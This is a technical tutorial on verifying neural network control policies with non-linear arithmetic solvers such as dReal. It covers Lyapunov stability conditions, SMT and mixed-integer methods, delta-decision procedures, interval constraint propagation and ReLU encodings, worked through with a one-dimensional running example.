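# Non-linear Real Arithmetic Solvers such as dReal for Verifying Neural Network Policies

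## What has to be proved about a neural policy in a non-linear system

A neural network can control a physical system by taking in the system's state and outputting a control action. For a drone, the state might be its tilt and speed, and the action a thrust for each rotor. Engineers mostly judge such networks in simulation. Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that the network and the system together behave as required from every state in some region, including states that no simulation reached. One way to get such a proof is to write the network, the equations of motion and the required property as a single formula over the real numbers, then have a program search for a state that violates the property. Equations of motion usually contain sines, products and other non-linear terms, so the program has to handle non-linear arithmetic. The best-known program of this kind is dReal.

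### Policies, plants and closed loops

A policy, or controller, is a function π that maps a state x to a control action u. The differential equation x' = f(x, u) describes the system being controlled, called the plant, where x' is the rate at which the state changes. Substituting u = π(x) gives the closed loop, x' = f(x, π(x)), whose motion depends only on the state. Each action changes the state from which the policy computes the next action.

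Controllers that run on computers act at intervals. Usually, the policy picks an action every Δ units of time and holds it constant in between (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*). If only the states at those instants matter, the closed loop becomes a recurrence, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where f now gives the next state instead of a rate of change. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, prefer this form because learned controllers take a noticeable time to compute each action.

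One small system will serve as the running example from here to the end. The plant is x' = sin x + u, with a single number x as its state. Left alone (u = 0), it drifts away from zero, since sin x is positive for small positive x and negative for small negative x. The policy is a network of two neurons,

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common activation function in neural networks. For positive x the first neuron is active, the second puts out zero, and u = −2x. For negative x the neurons swap roles and u is again −2x. The closed loop is therefore x' = sin x − 2x. Nobody needs a neural network to multiply by −2, but a reader can check every step of this example by hand.

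A proof about the differential equation does not cover its discrete-time version, even in this example. With steps of length h, the system becomes x_{t+1} = x_t + h(sin x_t − 2x_t). When h = 0.1, a start at x = 1 moves to 0.88 and on towards zero. When h = 2, the same start overshoots to −1.32 and then to about 2.0, moving further from zero each time. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, methods designed for continuous time did poorly on discrete-time systems.

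### Stability, and Lyapunov's way round the trajectories

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays if it starts there. In continuous time, that means f(x, π(x)) = 0. The running example has exactly one equilibrium, x = 0, because |sin x| < |2x| for every other x. By convention, the equilibrium of interest is at the origin, after a shift of coordinates if necessary.

An engineer wants the system to return to its equilibrium after a disturbance. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, split this into two requirements. For any chosen distance, however small, a trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium must stay within that distance of it. A trajectory that starts close enough must also converge to the equilibrium. A system that meets both requirements is asymptotically stable. The second requirement does not imply the first. In one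 of their examples, every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to a particular point on the unit circle, but that point is unstable because a state that starts just past it travels all the way round the circle before returning.

Checking these requirements head-on would take a formula for the trajectories, and most non-linear systems have none. The way round goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, and Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces it through energy. A pendulum with friction has no closed-form solution, but its total energy E obeys E' = −b·θ'², where b is the friction coefficient and θ' the angular speed. Energy never rises, so the pendulum must eventually come to rest. Lyapunov's method allows any function V to play the part of the energy, provided that

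- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region, and
- V'(x) < 0 for every other x in the region.

Here V' is the rate of change of V along the closed loop, which by the chain rule is the dot product of the gradient of V and f(x, π(x)). In discrete time, f(x, π(x)) is the next state, and the third condition becomes V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0. A function that meets all three conditions is a Lyapunov function, and its existence proves asymptotic stability.

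A Lyapunov function V turns a claim about infinitely long trajectories into a claim about single states, which a solver can check without simulating the system. However, someone has to find a suitable V, and it proves stability only where the Lyapunov conditions hold. For the system x' = −x + x³, Tedrake takes V = x²/2 and gets V' = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. A stability proof therefore always comes with a region, and showing which starting states it covers (the region of attraction) takes a further argument.

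For the running example the candidate is V = x². It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and

V' = 2x·x' = 2x(sin x − 2x).

V' is about −0.02 at x = 0.1 and about −2.32 at x = 1. It has the same value at x and −x, so whatever holds for positive states also holds for negative ones. These two values do not prove that V' is negative at the states in between.

### Why good reward is not enough

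In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the network to score higher. Kresse and colleagues point out that optimising reward on experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds a reason specific to control. A policy's actions affect which states come next, so its inputs are not a fixed set. Test runs cluster in the states the policy tends to visit and leave the rest of the state space unexamined.

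The running example shows how this can mislead. Suppose training had stopped with weights of 0.95 instead of 2, so that u = −0.95x, and every test run of the closed loop started between 0.6 and 1. In each run the state moves towards zero, V falls at every moment, and a reward for being near zero keeps improving. But the state settles at about 0.55, where sin x equals 0.95x, and never reaches zero. Between 0 and that point V' is positive (at x = 0.3 it is about +0.006), so the Lyapunov condition fails there, but none of the test runs enters that stretch. Here a tester would notice the runs stalling at 0.55. With a dozen state variables, a gap like this is much easier to miss.

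Even a perfectly trained policy can be unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k with a cost of x² + u² at each step. As in most reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less. The exactly optimal policy brings the state to zero only if γ is greater than 1/3. With γ = 0.2, the paper's formula gives u ≈ −0.62x, so the state grows by 38% at every step. This happens because control adds to the cost immediately, while a growing state adds to it mostly in later steps, which are discounted.

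A failed search for a Lyapunov function V does not show that a policy is bad. In the same example, an established recipe builds V from the policy's value function (its expected future cost) plus a quadratic term. This recipe yields a proof only for γ above 0.809, although the closed loop is also stable for γ between 1/3 and 0.809.

Checking the network by itself does not help much. A verifier can prove, for example, that a robot's policy never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Marzari and colleagues class this as step-wise verification, which covers a single decision and ignores the dynamics. It misses the case Kresse and colleagues describe, in which a car approaches an obstacle already too fast for braking to prevent the collision. The mistake happened several decisions earlier, at a state that looked harmless, and only a formula that contains both the plant and the policy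 can catch it.

### From "every state" to "no state"

The third Lyapunov condition has the form "for all x in the region, V'(x) < 0". Programs are better at searching for one thing than at surveying infinitely many, so verifiers turn the statement round. It is true exactly when no x in the region has V'(x) ≥ 0. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the work that brought dReal and neural Lyapunov functions together, negate the conditions in this way and get what they call the falsification constraint:

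x₁² + … + x_n² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V'(x) ≥ 0).

The first part excludes a tiny ball around the origin, where V and V' both shrink to zero and numerical error would make the comparison unreliable. A solution of the rest is a counterexample, a state at which V fails. If the constraint has no solution, the conditions hold at every state outside the ball. Sampling alone cannot establish this. Tedrake acknowledges that evaluating V and V' at many points works to some extent, but extending the result to the points in between requires extra assumptions about smoothness.

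In the running example V is positive by construction, so only the decrease is in question. The violation query is:

Is there an x with 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 2x(sin x − 2x) ≥ 0?

The lower limit of 0.1 keeps the query away from the origin, and the case −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.1 follows by symmetry. The query has no solution when the weights are 2. With weights of 0.95 it becomes 2x(sin x − 0.95x) ≥ 0, which has many solutions, including x = 0.3.

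### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming

Two families of general-purpose program can take such a query, and both work by splitting it into cases. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The background theory fixes what symbols such as < and + mean, for instance as the ordinary order and addition of real numbers (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, 2021). In the common "lazy" design, a SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and searches for a combination of truth values that would make the whole formula true. A theory solver then checks whether any actual numbers fit that combination. If none do, the SAT solver rules the combination out and searches for another. When no combinations are left, the formula is unsatisfiable. The theory solver's check is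 comparatively easy for linear arithmetic over the reals. Sines make it far harder, so dReal gives a slightly weaker kind of "yes", called δ-sat.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problems are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables are real and others must be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, an introduction from the maker of a leading commercial solver, describes the standard method, branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear problem, called the relaxation. If a variable that must be whole comes out fractional, the solver branches by splitting the problem in two. A teaching example from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya shows why rounding the relaxation's solution is not enough. It maximises x + y subject to −2x + 2y ≥ 1 and −8x + 10y ≤ 13, with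 x and y whole and non-negative. The relaxation has its optimum at (4, 4.5), but the best whole-number solution is (1, 2). Branching on y gives one problem with y ≤ 4 and another with y ≥ 5. The second has no solutions, so the search continues in the first. For a neural network, a 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU neuron is inactive or active, and linear inequalities tie the neuron's output to that variable.

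Both families can take exponential time in the worst case. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for the network alone, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every instance.

### Why network and plant do not fit together

The formula combines two kinds of function that suit different tools. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which is ideal for MILP. The plant usually contains curved functions such as sines. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to sin θ, and a tilted drone's sideways acceleration is proportional to its thrust multiplied by the sine of its tilt. The discrete-time condition also nests the two kinds, since V(f(x, π(x))) puts the policy network inside the plant and the plant inside the network V. When Wu and colleagues wrote this condition as a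 MILP, every constraint became linear except the one for the plant, which they had to enclose between piecewise-linear bounds. Polynomial methods have trouble with the network instead, because ReLU is not a polynomial. They handle the plant's products well, but its sines less directly.

Some researchers change the plant instead. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability benchmark for a two-dimensional quadrotor in which a shallow ReLU network, trained to imitate the quadrotor's dynamics, replaces the equations of motion. This removes all trigonometric functions, which makes the benchmark a clean test for verifiers. However, any proof applies to the network's dynamics, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between the two.

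Smooth activation functions such as tanh remove the case splits but add more non-linear terms. Chang and colleagues chose tanh for V because their continuous-time condition needs the derivative of V, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks. Their smallest illustration has V = tanh(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b) and the plant x₁' = −x₂², x₂' = sin x₁. Even here, the falsification constraint contains a tanh, a squared tanh, a square, a sine and products of these, joined by an "or". The main attraction of a solver for non-linear real arithmetic is that it accepts all of that as written, but it is slow. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial for a rival tool that computes bounds on graphics processors, Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that both SMT and MILP methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware.

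The running example is small enough to show where the difficulty ends up. Written out for a solver, with h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two neurons, the query asks for x, h₁, h₂ and u such that

Suppose the policy u = −2h₁ + 2h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), controls the system ẋ = sin x + u. To prove that V(x) = x² decreases along trajectories wherever 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a solver must show that no x in that range satisfies 2x(sin x + u) ≥ 0, where the left side is the time derivative of V.

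The two neurons give four cases. Both active or both inactive would require x = 0, and the first inactive with the second active would require x ≤ 0. All three contradict x ≥ 0.1, so linear arithmetic rules them out immediately. In the fourth case, with the first active and the second inactive, u = −2x, and a violation would require 2x(sin x − 2x) ≥ 0 somewhere on the interval from 0.1 to 1. A person can rule this out in one line, since sin x ≤ x for x ≥ 0 and therefore V' ≤ −2x² ≤ −0.02. A solver restricted to linear arithmetic cannot use this fact about the sine. It needs either a piecewise-linear approximation of the curve or a way of computing with the curve itself.

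## How solvers decide non-linear formulas

A solver's guarantees depend on the functions in the formula. If a formula contains only sums and products of real variables, an algorithm can always find the right answer, given enough time. No algorithm can do this for every formula that also contains sines. dReal accepts sines, but one of its two answers, δ-sat, allows a small error up to a bound δ that the user sets.

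### Formulas with only sums and products

Non-linear real arithmetic, in its strict sense, consists of polynomial equations and inequalities over real variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In 1948 the logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every such formula, including those with "for all" and "there exists". This raised the hope that engineers could write practical problems as formulas and have a program solve them, according to *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012). The amount of computation required has been one obstacle.

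The exact method in practical use is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975. The earlier system x' = −x + x³ shows how it works with one variable. There, V = x²/2 gives V' = −x² + x⁴, and the question is whether V' is ever zero or positive between 0.1 and 0.9. The polynomial has roots at −1, 0 and 1 and can change sign only at a root, so testing one point is enough for the whole interval. At x = 0.5 the polynomial is −0.1875, so V' is negative from 0.1 to 0.9.

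With several variables, CAD removes them one at a time. To remove y, it computes new polynomials in the remaining variables, whose roots mark every place where the pattern of signs along y can change. Then it does the same to the new polynomials. Each round produces more polynomials of higher degree, and the total running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) is about four billion for five variables and about 18 quintillion for six. Alternatives exist, some with better theoretical worst-case bounds, but *Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver* (Kremer, Reynolds et al., 2022) reports that they have seen little use.

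Z3, Yices and cvc5, three widely used general-purpose SMT solvers, all take this exact route for polynomials. Z3 and Yices assign actual numbers to variables as they search, a design known as model-constructing satisfiability (MCSAT). Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, illustrate it with the formula

x² = y and (y = −1 or y = 2) and (y ≥ 1 or x ≥ 1).

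Suppose the solver tries y = −1 first. No real x has a negative square, so it records that x² = y requires y ≥ 0 and drops y = −1. That leaves y = 2, and choosing x = √2 then satisfies every constraint. The solver stores √2 exactly, as the root of x² − 2 inside a small interval.

cvc5 starts from linear arithmetic and treats every product as one unknown number. Given x·y > 0, x > 1 and y < 0, its linear solver may propose x = 2, y = −1 and x·y = 1. cvc5 then adds the rule that a positive number times a negative number is negative, and the formula turns out to be unsatisfiable. If rules of this kind do not settle a formula, cvc5 falls back on a relative of CAD called cylindrical algebraic coverings. Kremer and colleagues ran the solvers on 11,552 polynomial benchmarks from SMT-LIB, the standard public collection, with 20 minutes for each. cvc5 solved 10,733, Yices 10,416 and Z3 10,343, so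 the terrible worst case is far from the usual one in that collection.

The exact method works for a ReLU policy on a polynomial plant, because each ReLU can be written as an "or" of two linear cases, but not for a pendulum, because its dynamics contain a sine.

### What a sine changes

The sine function has infinitely many evenly spaced roots, unlike a nonzero polynomial in one variable, which has finitely many, so formulas with sines can express whole numbers. The constraints 3 < p < 4 and sin p = 0 have exactly one solution, p = π. Once p is fixed, sin(p·n) = 0 holds exactly when n is a whole number. An algorithm that decided all formulas with products and sines could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues cite a later result that even one variable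 is enough for undecidability.

Formulas with exponentials but no sines are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. Formulas about a tanh policy controlling a polynomial plant would then be decidable, since tanh is a quotient of exponentials.

The whole-number proof requires n to be unbounded, so it does not apply to a verification query, which confines the state to a box such as 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 1. In 2012, Gao and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can decide formulas with sines and products when every variable is bounded. They thought it plausible that none can.

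General-purpose solvers handle sines by bounding them with simpler functions. According to its *Theory Reference*, cvc5 accepts the exponential, the square root, the six trigonometric functions and their inverses, and approximates them with tangents and secants. In the running example, for positive x, the violation 2x(sin x − 2x) ≥ 0 is the same as sin x ≥ 2x. If sin x is replaced by an unknown s between −1 and 1, a linear solver may propose x = 0.5 and s = 1, which is wrong because sin 0.5 is about 0.479. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downwards, so it stays below each of its tangents, and the tangent at 0.5 gives s ≤ 0.041 + 0.878x. Together with s ≥ 2x, this forces x below 0.04, which contradicts x ≥ 0.1 and settles the query. One line is enough here because the policy's 2x is much larger than sin x, but a query with a smaller margin takes more lines.

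In 2026, Gallego-Hernández and colleagues built a prototype for Yices that bounds the sine and the exponential with curves. It bounds the sine above and below with Taylor polynomials centred on its peaks and troughs. Every derivative of the sine is −1, 0 or 1 at those points, so π is the only irrational number in the polynomials, and the prototype encloses it between two fractions. No polynomial stays above the exponential everywhere, so the prototype uses quotients of polynomials for that upper bound. The exact polynomial method then handles the resulting constraints.

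Z3 has changed least in its support for trigonometric functions. The *RELEASE NOTES* for version 5.0.0 list several improvements to its polynomial engine but none for trigonometric functions. Z3 accepts these functions, but a Stack Overflow answer to Jenni's question, *support of trigonometric functions e g cos tan in z3*, warns that it will most likely return "unknown" on complicated formulas.

### The δ-decision theorem

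*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) changes the decision problem to one that an algorithm can solve. Its theorem applies to formulas of the form "there is an x in this box such that …", where every variable has a lower and an upper bound. The functions in the formula must be computable, which means that a program can calculate f(x) to any desired precision if it is given x precisely enough. Polynomials, sin, exp, max, the absolute value and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations all qualify, as do their combinations, including ReLU and tanh networks. Every computable function is continuous, so a policy that jumps between two actions does not qualify as a single function, but a formula can express it by joining its two branches with "or".

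Next, write every constraint as an equation f(x) = 0. An inequality f(x) ≥ 0 becomes f(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that may take any value from 0 up to some large bound. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each f(x) = 0 by |f(x)| ≤ δ. For every positive rational number δ, there is then an algorithm that always stops and returns one of two answers:

- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
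- δ-sat: the δ-weakened formula has a solution.

If the original formula has no solution but the weakened one does, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either.

The proof is short enough to follow. On a bounded box a computable function cannot change arbitrarily fast, so one can compute a spacing ε such that moving x by less than ε changes every f by less than δ/4. The algorithm lays a grid with that spacing over the box and evaluates every f at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If all the computed values at some point are smaller than δ/2 in size, that point solves the weakened formula. Otherwise some f has a true value of at least 3δ/8 at every grid point, and the points in between can bring it no closer to zero than δ/8. The original formula then has no solution. (With an "or" in the formula, the same reasoning applies to each alternative.)

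In the running example, 2x(sin x − 2x) changes at a rate of at most 5.24 between 0.1 and 1. With δ = 0.001, the grid spacing is just under 0.00005, so a single variable needs about 19,000 grid points. Checking a grid this way is impractical for a solver, but the argument shows that the weakened question is decidable.

An unsat answer applies to the original formula, without δ, so it proves the property if the solver has no bugs (discussed in a later section). A δ-sat answer, however, may be spurious. Suppose the range in the running query started at x = 0.01 instead of 0.1. V' would still be negative throughout the range, but only about −0.0002 at x = 0.01. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition accepts any V' of at least −0.001, so a solver may return δ-sat even though the policy satisfies the property.

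The solver's answer can also depend on how the query is written. For positive x, sin x − 2x ≥ 0 is equivalent to the original condition, but at x = 0.01 its left side is −0.01, well outside the tolerance. The weakened formula then has no solution between 0.01 and 1, so the solver has to return unsat. δ limits the error in the values of the formula's terms, so rescaling a term changes what the same δ allows.

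A smaller δ often removes a spurious answer, so for theorem proving Gao and colleagues recommend starting with any δ and reducing it whenever the answer is δ-sat. This does not work for sin x > 1, which has no solution, because every weakened version has one near π/2, however small δ is. Formulas whose truth does not depend on the weakening are called robust, and for these the algorithm decides the original question. However, for any class of formulas whose truth is undecidable, no algorithm can determine which ones are robust.

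No solver can decide every bounded formula exactly, without δ, if the formulas may contain arbitrary computable functions. For each computer program, Gao and colleagues define a computable number that is zero if the program runs forever and positive if it ever stops. A solver that could always test whether such a number equals zero would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They give a similar construction for formulas with δ but no bounds.

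### How hard the weakened problem is

The weakened problem is NP-complete for formulas with sums, products, exponentials and sines, so it is as hard as deciding whether a purely logical formula can be true. If the formula also contains solutions of differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

These results hold only if all variables lie within one fixed interval and all terms come from one fixed, finite set of functions that a program can evaluate in polynomial time. The second condition excludes unlimited nesting, because evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the number of layers. Gao and colleagues regard this restriction as a technicality, since one can always choose a set of functions large enough for the formulas at hand. However, a ten-layer neural network written as one nested term counts as a single function,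 so the theorem does not cover how running time grows with the network's depth.

NP-completeness is an enormous improvement on "undecidable", but it does not make large queries fast.

A version of the theorem covers formulas that mix "there exists" and "for all", which a designer needs to ask for a controller that works in every state. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) turned this version into practical procedures in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* by combining dReal's interval method with numerical optimisation and a search driven by counterexamples.

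### How often δ-sat is a false alarm

Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat answers by arguing that a system is hardly safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This is reasonable when δ represents something physical, such as sensor error, but it often represents slack in an equation that the designer knows exactly.

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues measured how often false alarms occur. They ran their Yices prototype, dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT on 2,512 formulas with sines and exponentials, allowing 1,000 seconds for each formula. With δ = 0.001, dReal returned 643 unsat and 558 δ-sat answers. The prototype proved 226 of dReal's 558 δ-sat formulas unsatisfiable, about 40%. dReal proved only 9 of the prototype's δ-sat formulas unsatisfiable. Running dReal with a δ a million times smaller gave very similar results.

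Part of the explanation is how each tool uses its tolerance, δ. dReal loosens every constraint by δ, while the prototype applies δ only when checking constraints that contain a sine or an exponential, and treats polynomials exactly. Unlike dReal, the prototype can also return a plain "sat". In total, it returned 101 sat, 954 unsat and 230 δ-sat results.

The formulas come from a 2018 collection that predates the work by Chang and colleagues that brought neural Lyapunov functions to dReal. The 40% figure is therefore not an estimate for neural policies, but it does show that a δ-sat answer is weak evidence of a real violation until someone evaluates the original formula at the point the solver found.

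### Inside dReal

dReal replaces the grid with boxes that it shrinks and splits, and a SAT solver takes care of the "or"s. The combination of a SAT solver with a solver for a particular theory goes by the name DPLL(T), after the initials of the four inventors of the underlying search (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) and T for theory. In dReal the theory solver is interval constraint propagation (ICP).

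On the running example, the SAT solver chooses "active" or "inactive" for each neuron and passes the resulting list of constraints to ICP. ICP reaches the sine constraint in only one of the four cases, when the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. If ICP returns δ-sat for any list, dReal stops and returns δ-sat. If ICP returns unsat for every list, dReal returns unsat.

ICP takes a box, meaning one interval for each variable, and a list of constraints joined only by "and". It relies on interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The interval computed for an expression contains every value the expression can take in the box, and possibly some it cannot.

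The first step, contraction (also called pruning), removes parts of the box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² is between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero. That half of the range for y can be removed, leaving [0, 2]. A sharper contraction solves the equation for y and gets [1, 1.42] directly. ICP goes through the constraints repeatedly until no interval shrinks further.

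If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no solution and ICP discards it. If the box remains and has a side longer than a limit ε, ICP splits it in two along such a side, puts both halves on a stack and continues with one of them. If all sides are shorter than ε, ICP stops and returns δ-sat with this box as evidence. If no boxes are left on the stack, it returns unsat. In the published algorithm, ε depends on δ in the same way the grid spacing did, so that no constraint can vary by more than δ inside a final box.

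Gao and colleagues proved that this procedure meets the δ-guarantee exactly when the contraction step never enlarges the box, never discards a solution, and never returns a box that interval arithmetic can already rule out. If the step discarded solutions, the solver could empty every box and return unsat for a formula that has solutions.

One example in dReal's repository is to find x, y and z between 0 and 10 such that sin x + cos y = z. dReal returns x between 1.24723 and 1.24758, y between 8.92906 and 8.92976, and z between 0.06815 and 0.06859. A point in this small box does not necessarily solve the equation exactly.

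The tolerance δ defaults to 0.001, and users can change it with the `--precision` option. dReal handles polynomials, trigonometric functions and their inverses, and exponentials, and Chang and colleagues used it with tanh. One demonstration on dReal's homepage adapts an inequality from the computer proof of Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing. The formula has a sine and a cosine inside an arcsine, and dReal returns unsat in under a second. Both examples use real variables and write their bounds as ordinary constraints.

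Development of dReal has stalled. The repository's installation instructions still name version 4.21.06.2, apparently from June 2021 given its number. In October 2026 the Python package index offered the same release, with ready-made packages only for Python versions up to 3.11. A third-party catalogue entry, gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025), lists the tool as not maintained. dReal still works, and Gallego-Hernández and colleagues used this release for their comparison.

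### The running example, box by box

After the Boolean search, the solver must decide whether sin x − 2x ≥ 0 for some x between 0.1 and 1. We can work through this by hand, at first without contraction, using only interval evaluation and splitting boxes at the midpoint. Sine is increasing on this range, so on a box [a, b], sin x is at most sin b and 2x is at least 2a. The upper bound on sin x − 2x is then sin b − 2a, and if it is negative, the solver can discard the box.

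| Box for x | Upper bound of sin x − 2x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 1] | 0.8415 − 0.2 = 0.6415 | split at 0.55 |
| [0.55, 1] | 0.8415 − 1.1 = −0.2585 | no solution |
| [0.1, 0.55] | 0.5227 − 0.2 = 0.3227 | split at 0.325 |
| [0.325, 0.55] | 0.5227 − 0.65 = −0.1273 | no solution |
| [0.1, 0.325] | 0.3193 − 0.2 = 0.1193 | split at 0.2125 |
| [0.2125, 0.325] | 0.3193 − 0.425 = −0.1057 | no solution |
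| [0.1, 0.2125] | 0.2109 − 0.2 = 0.0109 | split at 0.15625 |
| [0.15625, 0.2125] | 0.2109 − 0.3125 = −0.1016 | no solution |
| [0.1, 0.15625] | 0.1556 − 0.2 = −0.0444 | no solution |

After four splits, none of the five remaining boxes contains a solution, so the answer is unsat. This proves that V' is negative at every state from 0.1 to 1. The proof took nine evaluations, while the grid needed about 19,000.

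The first box failed because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x in sin x − 2x as if they were independent. Its upper bound of 0.6415 combines sin x at x = 1 with 2x at x = 0.1, although sin x − 2x is never above −0.1 in the box. For the same reason, interval arithmetic bounds x − x on [0, 1] between −1 and 1, although the value is always 0. Splitting helps because the overestimate shrinks as the box gets smaller.

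Other ways of computing the bound avoid the problem here. The derivative of sin x − 2x is cos x − 2, which is negative everywhere, so the function is largest at the left end of the box. Evaluating it once there gives the bound, −0.1.

Contraction also works well here. A violation needs 2x ≤ sin x. Since sin x is at most 0.8415 on the box, x can be at most 0.4208. The sine of 0.4208 is 0.4085, so x is at most 0.2043. Two more rounds reduce the upper limit on x to 0.1014 and then 0.0507, which is below the lower limit of 0.1, so the box is empty after four contractions and no splits.

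With the badly trained weights of 0.95, the condition becomes 0.95x ≤ sin x and the same steps give a different result. Repeated contraction lowers the upper limit from 1 towards 0.55 but no further, because every state between 0.1 and 0.55 violates the Lyapunov condition. The solver then splits the remaining box until it reaches a tiny one and returns δ-sat. Evaluating V' at a point in that box confirms that the violation is real.

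### Why extra state variables cost so much

In the worked example, a box had to be fairly narrow before the solver could discard it. The upper bound sin b − 2a is negative only if b is less than roughly twice a, so covering the range from 0.1 to 1 takes four or five boxes, and starting from 0.001 would take about ten. These counts are small, but they grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each of n variables needed five intervals, a complete covering would take 5ⁿ boxes, or 25 for two variables, 15,625 for six and about 244 million for twelve, the number of state variables in a standard quadrotor model.

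Contraction could in principle save most of this work, but it weakens as variables are added. Take three copies of the running example side by side, with states x, y and z between 0.1 and 1 and V = x² + y² + z². The violation query now asks whether

2x(sin x − 2x) + 2y(sin y − 2y) + 2z(sin z − 2z) ≥ 0.

Each of the three terms is negative, so a person can see that there is no solution. Interval arithmetic, however, gives each term an upper bound of 2 × 0.6415 ≈ 1.28. To shrink the interval for x, the solver has to allow for the other two terms reaching their upper bounds, which total 2.57. The x-term never drops below −2.32, so contraction excludes no value of x. The solver has to split the intervals first, and halving the interval of each of n variables once produces 2ⁿ boxes.

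A solver needs fewer boxes than a uniform covering because it splits only where bounds are still too loose, and it may eliminate large parts of the state space with a few big boxes. A good splitting order and sharper bounds, such as the one from the derivative, can also greatly reduce the number of boxes. These improvements reduce the base of the exponential but not the exponent, as one would expect for an NP-complete problem.

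The policy can also add dimensions. If the formula has a variable for each neuron's output, the solver has an interval to shrink for each one, even though the state determines its value. The number of these variables and the looseness of their intervals depend on how the network is encoded in the formula.

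## Ways to write a neural network as a non-linear formula

Each neuron in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, which is a linear equation that any solver accepts. The activation function, which turns this sum, the neuron's input x, into its output y, is harder to put into a formula. There are several ways to write the ReLU function, y = max(0, x), all with exactly the same solutions. Some need an extra variable for each neuron, some need bounds on x, and loosening a formula by δ, as dReal does, affects them very differently.

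A formula can substitute each layer of the network into the next or give every neuron its own variables. Substitution leaves only the state as a variable, but the formula grows fast. With three hidden layers of 64 neurons, an output written out in full mentions first-layer neurons 64³ = 262,144 times. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The formula then grows only in proportion to the network's size, but the solver has to track intervals for every neuron.

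### Cases and maxima

The most literal encoding is an "or" of two cases:

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0).

A ReLU y = max(0, x) can be written as two cases: either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0. The cases cover every x and agree at x = 0, so the encoding is exact. Most SMT solvers also accept the ReLU as "if x ≥ 0 then x else 0", which dReal rewrites with new variables before it starts solving. The SAT solver then picks a case for each neuron, and in the worst case it must try exponentially many combinations. Katz and colleagues report that this happens in practice, so the approach works only for very small networks.

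Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, has ReLU built in as a constraint between two variables. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU constraint, repairs these violations, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the violations keep recurring. Katz and colleagues tested it on networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It could ignore or discard many of the neurons, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Everything else in a Reluplex formula has to be linear, so the formula cannot include a plant whose dynamics contain a sine.

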